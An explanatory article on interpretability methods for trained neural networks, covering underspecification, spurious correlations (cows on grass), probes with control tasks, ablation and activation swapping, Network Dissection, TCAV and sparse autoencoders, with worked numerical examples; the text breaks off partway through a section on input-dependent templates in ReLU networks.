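# Template matching, compositionality and spurious correlations: what interpretability asks about a trained network

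## What does it mean to ask what a network has learned?

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. Researchers often apply it to networks that already work. An image classifier may correctly name the object in most photographs without anyone knowing how it does so. It may compare the photograph with stored patterns (template matching), detect parts and check how they fit together (composition), or rely on something that merely accompanied the right answer in its training data (a spurious correlation). These methods can give the same answer on familiar inputs but different answers on unfamiliar ones, so anyone who has to trust the network needs to know which method it uses.

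### What training leaves open

A neural network is a calculation carried out in layers of units. For a given input, each unit outputs one number, called its activation. The unit computes this number by multiplying the previous layer's activations by adjustable numbers called weights, adding the products, and applying a simple fixed function to the sum, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. The activations of a layer together form a vector. In an image classifier, the first layer receives pixel values and the last produces a score for each class. In a language model, the input is text and the final scores rank the possible next words.

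Nobody sets the weights by hand. Training starts from random weights, runs the network on examples and sums up its errors in a single number, the loss. Backpropagation, a procedure that works backwards from the output layer, then calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss. The training program makes those changes and repeats the cycle a great many times. Nothing in the procedure refers to how the task ought to be solved. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, draw the consequence: two features that reduce the loss equally well are equally good choices as far as training goes. (A feature is a direction in a layer's activations, or a single unit, that responds to some property of the input.)

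The usual check is a test set, a batch of examples held back from training. It can show that a network has only memorised its training examples. But both sets of examples come from the same source, so a cue that accompanied the right answer in training also accompanies it in the test.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) named this gap. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different networks whose average loss on data from the training source is about equally close to the minimum. The paper's simplest example is an epidemic model rather than a neural network. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference, so many pairs of β and D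 fit the data equally well, and some of these pairs predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

The same team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard neural network for classifying images, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. On the ordinary test set their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a spread of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test photographs the average fell to 19.7% and the spread grew to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary test set barely predicted its score on the corrupted images. A larger network with far more pre-training did better throughout, but its copies still had a spread of 1.9 points on images with reduced contrast. The copies had therefore learned different things, but the experiment does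 not show what those things were.

### Four ways to tell a cow from a camel

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) includes a thought experiment in which a network has to tell cows from camels, and most of the cows in its training photographs stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. If every cow were on grass, every camel were on sand, and every animal were shown whole and from the side, at least four solutions would score equally well on test photographs from the same source.

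A network could recognize a cow in a photograph by storing several patterns of a complete standing cow and comparing the animal with each of them, usually by an inner product, which multiplies corresponding entries and adds the results. It could instead detect a head, legs and a tail, and require that the head join the neck and the legs hang from the body. It could detect the same parts and add up the evidence regardless of where they appear in the picture. It could also ignore the animal and respond to grass.

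We can tell these solutions apart with three new photographs. In the table, the cow in an unfamiliar pose and the cow in shuffled pieces are both still on grass. "Unreliable" means that the network finds no good match for either animal, so its answer is more or less arbitrary.

| Solution | Cow on sand | Cow in an unfamiliar pose | Cow in shuffled pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-cow templates | cow | unreliable | unreliable |
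| Parts in the right arrangement | cow | cow | unreliable |
| Parts in any arrangement | cow | cow | cow |
| Grass in the background | camel | cow | cow |

No two of the photographs are enough to tell the four networks apart. Without the cow on sand, for instance, the network that ignores the arrangement of parts looks the same as the grass detector. Both get the shuffled cow "right", one because the parts are there and the other because the grass is, so a success can be misread. The entries also assume that each network uses only one method. A template that took in some of the background would do worse on sand, and a real network may well mix several of the four.

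A network can classify photographs well even if it ignores how their parts are arranged. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) describes a network that scores patches of 33 by 33 pixels separately and averages the scores, regardless of where the patches were. The correct label was among its five highest-scoring labels for 87.6% of the ImageNet test photographs. Brendel and Bethge point out that such a network would score five unconnected wheels higher as a bicycle than a photograph of a bicycle.

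Real photographs of cows on beaches also provide evidence, though it is messier. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows a commercial image-tagging service that labelled a cow in a pasture with 99% confidence. For two beach scenes with cows, its top five labels included "beach" and "water" but never "cow". Those are single photographs. The paper's main experiment used fixed wildlife cameras. A classifier made errors on 19% of images from the cameras that had supplied its training data, and on 41% from other cameras in the same region. Cropping the images to the animal removed most of the scenery, but the error still rose from 8% on the training cameras to almost 20% on the others. In photographs from the field, unlike the invented ones in the table, a new location changes the background, lighting and viewing angle all at once.

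Even perfect behavioural tests would not show how a network is organised inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) studies tiny networks that take a pixel's coordinates and output its colour. Because the coordinates are the only input, the picture is a complete record of what such a network does. One network, which drew a skull, came from Picbreeder, an open-ended search in which evolved networks build on earlier ones. Another was conventionally trained to draw the same skull. The Picbreeder network kept separate aspects of the picture in separate places, while the conventionally trained one split single regularities into disconnected copies and mixed them with others. Varying individual weights changed the Picbreeder network's image in far more meaningful ways than it changed the other's.

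These networks each draw one picture, and the suggestion that large models have the same disorder is explicitly a hypothesis. The skull networks do show, more narrowly, that networks can behave identically on every possible input while computing their outputs in very different ways. A follow-up, *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), argues that well-organised solutions are rare among all the solutions to a given problem.

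### Content, form and relation to the task

Three things vary independently in the table, so ranking its entries with composition at the top and spurious correlation at the bottom would conflate them.

Which concepts a network recognises is a question about content, such as grass, horns, fur or the outline of a cow. Whether it uses templates or composition is a question about the form of its computation, whatever the content. Whether a cue is spurious depends on how the cue relates to the task. A network can use a crude method on a legitimate object by matching a template of a whole cow. It can also use sophisticated composition to detect a spurious cue, for example by detecting posts and rails, checking that the rails run between the posts, and using the resulting fence as evidence for "cow".

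Brendel and Bethge's networks did something similar. They often identified the tench, a large freshwater fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers like to hold up their catch for the camera. A better network might combine the fingers into a whole hand. That would make it more compositional, but it would still be identifying the fish by the person holding it.

We cannot tell from the weights alone whether a correlation is spurious. The same grass detector would be appropriate in a network that classifies landscapes. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past, which makes spuriousness partly a judgement about the world. Data can sometimes inform that judgement. If 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on grass and 90% in another, the link between cow and grass varies with the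 circumstances, which is a reason to distrust it.

A network can end up with such a cue in two ways. Sometimes the cue improves the test score. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had already marked the lesions that worried them. The ink reflected the doctor's judgement, which may have drawn on information that was not in the image, so a network that ignored it would have scored worse. In other cases, which they think are common, a good solution and a bad one score the same, and which one the network learns depends on the random seed. They trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to rate how similar two sentences are. All the versions agreed with human ratings about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90. But the correlation between their gender associations for professions and American employment statistics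 ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The first problem calls for better data, while for the second it could be enough to check which solution a trained copy has learned.

### Encoded and relied on

A network encodes a concept if someone can read the concept from its activations, and relies on the concept if changing it changes the output. If a researcher finds that the cow classifier's activations distinguish grass from sand, the classifier encodes that difference but may not rely on it. Fel and colleagues give the example of a program that screens résumés. An outsider can see that a résumé mentions the applicant's gender, and the network's activations may well represent it, but finding out whether the score depends on gender requires examining the network's own computation.

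Researchers study the first half of this distinction with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a concept from the network's activations. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, points out that a probe's accuracy shows a correlation between the activations and the concept, but the original network may not use that information. For example, a probe could read a concept from a unit whose outgoing weights are all zero, even though that unit has no effect on the network's output.

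Observational evidence comes from recording what occurs together, without changing the network or its inputs. Interventional evidence comes from changing something and seeing what follows. The older and simpler way to intervene is to edit the input, as the psychologist Oskar Pfungst did in 1907 with Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic. Hans answered 50 of 56 questions correctly when he could see the person asking, but only 2 of 35 when he wore blinders, because he had been reading the questioner's posture. Some critics hold that a proper test must also give the horse false cues on purpose and check whether it reliably answers wrongly. The cow classifier can be tested in both ways. Removing the grass from a picture of a cow shows whether the network needs that cue, and putting grass behind a camel shows whether the cue is enough to override the animal.

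In ablation, the researcher intervenes inside the network by setting a unit's activation to zero, or to its average over many inputs, then runs the rest of the calculation and records how the output changes. When a feature is a direction, given by a vector v of length one, ablation subtracts the part of the activation vector z that lies along v, leaving z − (z·v)v.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) compared what BERT encodes with what it relies on. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property, removed the directions it used, trained another on what remained, and repeated this until no linear probe could beat always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words. Probes could identify the part of speech (noun, verb and so on) with 92% accuracy, and removing that information cut word prediction accuracy from 94% to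 62%. Removing the same number of random directions lowered accuracy by only about four points, so most of the drop came from losing the part-of-speech information. Probes could also identify where a phrase begins with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing, but removing that information made almost no difference to word prediction, which rose by 0.2 points.

That result comes from runs in which BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing the phrase boundaries lowered its score by 0.8 points, slightly more than the 0.3 points lost by removing random directions. They also suggest that BERT may have used the boundaries in an earlier layer and no longer needed them at the end. A finding about whether a network relies on a feature therefore applies to a particular layer and task.

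Ablation can understate or overstate a unit's importance. If two units carry the same information, removing either may change nothing, and someone who tests them one by one will conclude that neither matters. An intervention may also damage more than its target. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes a trade-off in which more powerful interventions may remove a concept more thoroughly but also do more harm to the rest of the layer.

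A less disruptive method is to swap activations instead of deleting them. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains it with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that some group of units holds the sum of the first two. To test this, researchers run the network on 1, 2, 3 and then on 4, 5, 6, and copy the group's activations from the second run into the first. If the hypothesis is right, the output changes from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the sum could be read from the group but no later part of the network used it, the output would stay at 6. An ablation would show that the group matters, while the swap also tests what it contributes.

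The methods that researchers apply to trained networks differ mainly in what they observe or change.

- Stress tests run the network on specially chosen or edited inputs, as in Waterbirds, a benchmark that places land birds and water birds against each other's backgrounds.
- Saliency maps mark the pixels or words that most affect an output.
- Probes test whether a concept that the researcher has named in advance is legible in a layer.
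- Sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few learned features, produce candidate concepts without such a list.
- Ablation and swapping change activations and measure the effect on the output.
- Circuit analysis traces which features feed into which others, until the connections account for an identifiable piece of the computation.

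## Which concepts does a network recognise?

To find out whether the cow classifier relies on grass, researchers first need to know whether anything inside it responds to grass. This requires matching the network's activations to named concepts. In Network Dissection, researchers start with a single unit and look for a concept that describes it. With linear probes and concept activation vectors, they start with a named concept and look for a matching direction in a layer's activations. With sparse autoencoders, they find the directions first and name them afterwards.

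### Naming single units

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) studied convolutional networks, in which each unit applies the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. A unit therefore produces a grid of activations, called its activation map, with high values wherever the picture matches its weights.

The method takes a trained network and a collection of photographs in which people have marked which pixels show which concept. Bau and colleagues merged several such collections into one, called Broden, with labels for 1,197 colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. The method then names a unit in five steps.

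1. Run the network on every photograph and record the unit's activation map.
2. Find the threshold that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the collection.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its photograph and mark the pixels that reach the threshold. These pixels are the unit's mask.
4. Score the overlap between the mask and the labelled pixels of each concept.
5. Name the unit after the concept with the highest score, provided that the score is above 0.04.

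The score is the intersection over union:

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

Here M_k(x) is the mask of unit k on photograph x, L_c(x) is the set of pixels labelled with concept c, the bars denote the number of pixels, and the sums run over the photographs. Suppose a unit's mask covers 400 pixels in all, people labelled 600 pixels "wheel", and 200 pixels belong to both. The union is 400 + 600 − 200 = 800 pixels, so the score is 200/800 = 0.25.

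That would be a very good score. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer account of the method, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) single out units for buses and aeroplanes for scoring above 0.25. The threshold is only 0.04, which the same two areas would reach with 39 shared pixels, less than a tenth of the mask. A score can never exceed the smaller area divided by the larger one. If the mask covers 0.5% of the collection and the concept covers 5%, the score cannot exceed 0.1, even if every pixel of the mask lies on the concept.

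Zhou and colleagues compared the automatic names with human judgement, using a version of AlexNet, an early image classifier, that they had trained to recognise 205 kinds of scene. People looked at the image patches that activated each unit most strongly and described what the patches had in common. A unit counted as interpretable if raters accepted the description. The last column of the table gives the share of interpretable units for which raters also accepted the name from Network Dissection.

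| Layer | Interpretable units | Colours and textures | Objects, parts and scenes | Automatic name accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 55 | 2 | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 98 | 26 | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 108 | 137 | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 91 | 158 | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 35 | 151 | 71% |

Colours and textures dominate the early layers, and objects dominate the later ones. In the last layer, 114 units respond to objects, although the network was trained only on scene labels. The units' automatic names are much less reliable than the counts might suggest, especially in the first layer, where raters rejected most of them. The few units missing from the middle columns respond to materials.

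A network's task affects which detectors it develops. A network trained to colour greyscale photographs had almost no colour detectors. When Zhou and colleagues retrained an object-recognition network on scenes, one unit that had responded to dogs came to respond to cows, which are common in pastures.

Individual units can match many more concepts than random directions in the same layer do. Bau and colleagues showed this with the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. They multiplied the layer's activations z by a random rotation matrix Q, so that each new "unit" was a weighted mixture of all the old ones, and ran the method again. The number of different concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. The rotation destroys no information, because a network that receives Qz can rotate it back to z and then compute whatever the original network computed. Zhou and colleagues also retrained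 the upper layers from scratch, and accuracy reached 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with the rotated ones. Two networks can therefore be equally accurate while one has far more units that people can name.

Network Dissection cannot find a concept that is missing from its labelled photographs. A unit that responded perfectly to surgical ink would get either no name or a wrong one. The method also uses only the strongest 0.5% of each unit's activations. It gives each unit a single concept, though later versions allow logical formulas such as "water and not blue". Because it only records activations, it can show what a unit responds to but not whether the network's answer depends on that unit.

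### From units to directions

The rotation test compared units with random directions, so it did not show whether carefully chosen directions would match concepts better than units do. There is reason to expect they would, because many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

It can be hard to tell whether a unit is polysemantic. Zhou and colleagues show one unit that responds to horses and dogs, and another that responds to white ellipsoids and jet aircraft. They regard these as generalisations, which seems fair, since a jet's fuselage is more or less a white ellipsoid. A unit that responded to horses and traffic lights would be harder to explain that way.

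The usual explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction. Suppose a layer has only two units, and training has given stripes the direction (1, 0), wheels the direction (0, 1) and fur the direction (0.7, 0.7). The first unit responds to both stripes and fur, so we can't tell from that unit alone which is in the picture. But we can tell by taking the inner product of the activation vector with each of the three directions. For a picture of fur, this gives 0.7 for stripes, 0.7 for wheels and about 1 for fur, so the highest value correctly identifies fur.

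Superposition fails if too many features are present at once. Stripes and wheels together give the vector (1, 1), and so would strong fur. Superposition therefore makes sense only if most features are absent from most inputs. In that case, researchers need to look for a direction, and the individual units are just the axes that are easiest to inspect.

### Linear probes and their controls

A linear probe finds a direction for a concept that the researcher has named in advance. The researcher trains the probe, a classifier, on activation vectors from one layer, each with a label such as "noun" or "verb", and measures its accuracy on activations that it did not see in training. For an activation vector z, the probe computes softmax(Az + b), where each row of the matrix A is the direction for one label, b adds a constant to each score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training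 adjusts A and b but does not change the network.

If the probe is accurate, the activations may well represent the concept. But the probe is itself a trained classifier, and it may have learned the task from the labels, using the activations only to identify each word. To tell these cases apart, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave probes a second task. In the real task, a probe had to assign one of 45 part-of-speech tags to each word, using activations from the language model ELMo. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary received one of the 45 tags at random and kept it in every sentence. "Cat" might always be tag 3, for example, and a probe could only get this right by memorising the tag for that word.

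The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with an extra layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The extra layer improved accuracy by 0.1 points on parts of speech and, through memorisation, by 21.6 points on the control task. When Hewitt and Liang cut the layer to ten units, accuracy on parts of speech was 97.2% and the control score fell to 80.6%.

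Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer. A probe that can identify the word can often predict its part of speech from that alone.

This observation also points to a weakness in the control. The random tags depend on word identity, which the activations contain, so a high control score partly reflects the layer and not only the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) makes this objection after its own kind of probe scored 74% on a control task. That probe ranked worst on selectivity among the probes compared, although other experiments in the paper had pointed to the opposite conclusion.

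A control task therefore has to match the particular cheat that the researcher is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) provides a recent example. Its probes predict which activation vectors from a language model's written reasoning will lead to success when researchers transplant them. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well simply by working out how far along it is. One of the controls shuffles the labels among vectors from the same position, which removes everything except position. All 50 probes at the layers that the paper concentrates on beat this control, by an average of 0.28 for one language model and 0.26 for the other. (The measure is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure.)

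Even a selective probe shows only that a layer encodes a concept, not that the network uses it. Elazar and colleagues could read phrase boundaries from BERT, but removing that information hardly changed its predictions.

### Concept activation vectors

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) measures how a network's output would change if its activations moved in the direction of a concept. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method for image classifiers. To test whether stripes matter for "zebra", a researcher needs pictures of striped things, random pictures, and photographs of zebras. As few as 30 examples of a concept were enough in some of the paper's experiments, and the concept need not be one of the network's labels.

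The researcher first trains a linear classifier to separate the activations of the striped pictures from those of the random ones. The concept activation vector v is the vector of length one at right angles to the boundary between the two groups, pointing towards the striped side. The next step is to calculate, for each photograph x of a zebra, how fast the zebra score rises as its activation vector z moves in that direction:

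S(x) = lim(ε→0) [h(z + εv) − h(z)] / ε = ∇h(z) · v

Here h(z) is the zebra score that the rest of the network computes from z, and ∇h(z) is its gradient, the list of rates at which the score changes with each activation. If a layer had two units, with gradient (2, −1) and concept vector (0.6, 0.8), S(x) would be 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. Because this is positive, a small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra score.

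What comes out is the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive:

TCAV score = (number of zebra photographs with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra photographs)

A score of 0.9 means that moving towards "striped" would raise the zebra score in nine out of ten photographs. Kim and colleagues found that stripes mattered for zebras, red for fire engines and Siberian huskies for dogsleds in two widely used classifiers.

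Any two sets of pictures will yield a vector, even if the first set has no theme. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with new random pictures each time. They keep the concept only if the average score differs significantly from 0.5, the value expected if the direction were unrelated to the class.

The score measures how often a concept raises the zebra score, regardless of the amount. A concept that raises it slightly in every photograph gets a perfect 1, while one that raises it enormously in half of them gets 0.5. The measure also describes the effect of an infinitesimal step, so it may not predict what would happen if the stripes disappeared altogether.

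Less obviously, the vector captures whatever the example pictures have in common, which may not be the concept the researcher had in mind. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes. They sensibly suggest using such rankings to find biases in the examples, but researchers who don't check may miss them. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) adds that vectors for different concepts can be entangled, that a concept's vectors in two layers may have different effects, and that a vector can depend on where in the picture the concept appeared. Position matters because the vector has a separate entry for each unit at each place in the activation map. If the stripes in the examples were mostly in the middle, the vector may represent stripes in the middle rather than stripes anywhere in the picture.

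### Dependence on the labelled dataset

Network Dissection and TCAV both need labelled pictures, and researchers have usually used whichever collection had the labels. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how much this choice matters. They explained one scene classifier twice, once with ADE20k and once with Pascal, two labelled collections that are both part of Broden.

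Network Dissection labelled 123 units using ADE20k and then Pascal, and 60 of them received very different names. One unit was a pool-table detector according to ADE20k and a horse detector according to Pascal. Another changed from "washer" to "bicycle". TCAV learned a vector for each of 32 concepts from each collection. The cosine between the two versions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged about 0.08, so they were almost as far apart as two random directions in a layer with hundreds of units.

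Ramaswamy and colleagues also fitted a simple model that predicts the network's answer from the concepts people had labelled in each picture. The top concepts for an ice-hockey arena were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. They suspect the results differ because the two datasets contain different things. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures and 0.5% of those in ADE20k.

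Both names for a unit could be right if the unit is polysemantic. It might respond to pool tables and to horses, and each collection would reveal only one of these responses. Ramaswamy and colleagues considered this and found that the name from one collection usually scored below 0.04 in the other. That counts against the idea but doesn't rule it out, because a low score could also mean that the concept is rare in that collection. The mask covers about 0.5% of any collection, so if horses covered only 0.01% of ADE20k, "horse" could not score above 0.02 there, even if the unit responded to every horse.

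Each vector classified the pictures in its own collection well, with an average AUC of 92% on ADE20k and 88% on Pascal. A layer with hundreds of units may have many directions that separate pictures with chairs from pictures without, and training a classifier will find whichever works best against the other things in its collection. So a low cosine does not show that the network has no representation of chairs, but it does show that a TCAV score is specific to a vector learned from one set of pictures. The repeated runs with new random pictures do not test for this, because the pictures of the concept stay the same.

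Zhou and colleagues had already acknowledged that their results depend on the vocabulary of labels. Ramaswamy and colleagues still support using concepts, but recommend labelled pictures that resemble the network's training data, and admit that few suitable collections exist. They tested each method on only one network.

Their second criticism is that the concepts can be harder to learn than the scenes they are meant to explain. If a network recognises a bathroom by first recognising a toilet and a bathtub, these objects should be easier to learn than "bathroom". The researchers trained linear classifiers on another network's activations and found the reverse. On a precision score that corrects for how common each label is, the median was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, more than any of the five concepts that an existing method used to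 explain it. These results cast doubt on such explanations but don't disprove them, because a network that combines several unreliable cues can recognise the whole better than any of the parts. The results for "pasture" were less clear-cut. It scored 19.2%, while "cow", one of the five concepts in its explanation, scored 63.7%.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder needs no labelled pictures, so it can in principle find features that nobody thought to look for, including shortcuts. It takes many activation vectors from one layer and produces a dictionary of directions and, for each input, a short list of the directions that are active and how strongly.

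The method takes superposition literally. If each activation vector x is a sum of a few feature directions, a second network might be able to work out which ones. Its encoder computes the feature activations z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the original vector as x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec. Each column of W_dec is one direction in the dictionary. Training minimises the average of

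‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the original vector and its reconstruction. The second is the sum of all feature activations multiplied by a constant λ, and it pushes most activations to zero. A larger λ leaves fewer features active and makes the reconstruction worse.

This objective has a loophole. If the encoder halves every feature activation and the decoder doubles every direction, the reconstruction stays the same but the penalty falls by half. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) explains that researchers close the loophole by fixing the length of each direction or by including that length in the penalty. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations.

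The features have no names when training ends. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) used an autoencoder to turn each vector of 768 activations from an aircraft classifier into 8,192 features. To name the 100 most active features, Sharma collected the 50 image patches that activated each one most and looked for what they had in common. One feature responded to the struts between the wings of biplanes. Two others responded to fuselage windows, one on airliners and the other on business jets. But the feature for the rear landing gear of the Boeing 737 also responded to the area around the engine, so the autoencoder had not eliminated all polysemantic features.

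Language models are often too large for this kind of inspection, so researchers have another language model write the descriptions and score them. Either way, the description is usually based on the examples that activate a feature most strongly, and the feature may do something quite different when it is weakly active.

### Which features are real?

Sparse autoencoders attracted a lot of enthusiasm in 2023 and 2024, but a run of disappointing results followed in 2025. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) lists findings from that year that the features generalise poorly from one task to another, depend heavily on the random starting weights, and do worse than hoped in practical applications. The paper then examines whether the usual tests of quality can detect a bad dictionary of features.

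The first experiment used synthetic activations, so the true directions were known. Each activation vector combined about 20 of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Some directions were common and others rare, as seems to be the case in real networks. Four kinds of autoencoder reproduced about 71% of the variation in the vectors. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, which keeps the k largest activations, recovered 43%. When every direction was equally common, that design found 99.9% of them, while another found 3 out of 3,200. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the true directions.

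The second experiment used real language models and restricted autoencoders. Some kept their directions fixed at random starting values, some kept their encoder fixed in the same way, and others let the directions move only a limited distance. The restricted versions did almost as well as the ordinary ones. They scored 0.87, against 0.90 for the ordinary versions, on how well descriptions fitted the features, 0.69 against 0.72 on finding known concepts with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing the model's behaviour.

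One of the handicaps behind these numbers is milder than it sounds. In the version with limited movement, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, so it could turn by up to 37 degrees, which may be enough to learn something useful. The experiment shows that the standard scores are not enough to validate a dictionary, but it does not show that ordinary autoencoders learn nothing.

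Some of the defects may be fixable. Brzozowski and Chung report that about 20% of the features in a standard autoencoder with roughly 4,000 features never activate, and that two training runs with different random seeds often produce different dictionaries. Each feature has one direction in the encoder, which detects it, and another in the decoder, which writes it back. The two directions agree in good features but are nearly perpendicular in many others. In tests on two fairly small language models, forcing their inner product to equal 1 brought the share of dead features close to zero and made separate runs more alike. A stable dictionary could still be wrong if every run made the same mistake.

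Testing many features at once can also produce false positives. Suppose a researcher tests 32,000 features for a link with positive film reviews and accepts any result that chance would produce at most 5% of the time. About 1,600 features would pass even if none had such a link. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this by limiting the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among all those accepted.

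The technique gives each feature an artificial twin, called a knockoff. The twins have the same correlations with one another as the real features do, but they carry no additional information about the reviews. A classifier then receives both sets and learns a weight for each member. A feature's score W is the size of its own weight minus the size of its twin's. If a feature is useless, its twin is as likely to win as it is, so the large negative scores give an estimate of how many of the large positive ones are due to luck. The method accepts features above the smallest threshold t for which

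(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q

where q is the false discovery rate that the researcher will tolerate.

Enkhbayar applied this to the 512 most active features from one layer of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, with q = 0.1. The method accepted 129 of them, of which about 13 should be false positives. The test could not link the other 75% to sentiment, but they may respond to something else, such as French text or legal language, so Enkhbayar goes too far in describing them as noise or spurious correlation. The guarantee depends on the twins imitating the real features properly. Enkhbayar built them as if the activations followed a bell curve, whereas the activations of a sparse autoencoder are never negative and often exactly zero.

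A feature can pass this kind of test and still make little or no difference to the output. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give the language model Gemma-2-9B the words "In Turkey, people commonly speak", which it continues with "Turkish" with a probability of 0.349. They had ranked the features relevant to this task using a statistical method that controls false discoveries. Ablating the top feature barely changed the probability, while ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403. They chose the example afterwards as an illustration, but they also prove a general result behind it. Ordinary inputs show how the output varies only along directions in which the activations naturally vary. An ablation can push the activations in some other direction, about which the correlations contain no information.

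The gradient does contain that information, at least for small changes. Guo and colleagues multiply the change an ablation makes to the activations by the gradient of the output, much as TCAV does with a concept vector. Across four combinations of language model and autoencoder, this product correctly predicted whether an ablation would raise or lower the output in 91–97% of the cases where the ablation had any effect. Linear probes were right in 17–35% of those cases. Features chosen by gradient also had larger effects on new prompts than features chosen by correlation, rank tests or the size of a probe's weights.

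## Is the network matching stored templates?

A list of the concepts that a network recognises leaves open how it gets from them to an answer. Template matching is the simplest possibility, and a linear classifier, which has no hidden layers, can do nothing else. It has one list of weights w_c for each class c, with one weight per pixel, and gives a picture x the score

s_c(x) = w_c · x + b_c

The inner product is large when the picture is bright where the weights are positive and dark where they are negative. The bias b_c raises or lowers the score by the same amount for every picture. Printing the weights as a picture shows the classifier's template for that class. Cows facing left and cows facing right have to share a single template, which usually ends up as a blur of both.

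Deep networks do much better than this, but a broad family of them still compare the picture with one template per class. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018) proved this in *Mad Max*, an expanded version of their conference paper *A Spline Theory of Deep Learning*. In these networks, the templates change from picture to picture.

### Templates that depend on the input

Take a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. For any particular picture, each hidden unit either passes its sum on unchanged or outputs zero. On that picture, ReLU therefore has the same effect as multiplying by a diagonal matrix D[x], which has a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. The scores are

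s(x) = W₂ D[x] (W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = A[x]x + B[x]

with A[x] = W₂ D[x] W₁ and B[x] = W₂ D[x] b₁ + b₂. Row c of A[x] has one entry per pixel, just like w_c in the linear classifier, and the score for class c is the inner product of this row with the picture, plus an offset.

More layers only add more matrices to the product. A convolution is a matrix, and so is max-pooling, which selects the largest of several neighbouring activations. The final softmax doesn't change the network's answer, because it keeps the classes in the same order.

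The picture affects A[x] only by determining which units are on and which activations max-pooling keeps. Pictures that agree on both share the same templates. Together they form a region of the space of possible pictures, and within that region the network is exactly a linear classifier.

A "picture" of two pixels is enough to show what this adds. Let the score be

f(x) = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁)

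| Picture | First unit | Second unit | Template | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 2 | 0 | (1, −1) | 2 |
| (1, 3) | 0 | 2 | (−1, 1) | 2 |
| (2, 2) | 0 | 0 | on the boundary between the two | 0 |

The third picture is the midpoint of the other two. A single template with a bias always gives a midpoint the average of the other two scores, which is 2, so no linear classifier could produce these three scores.

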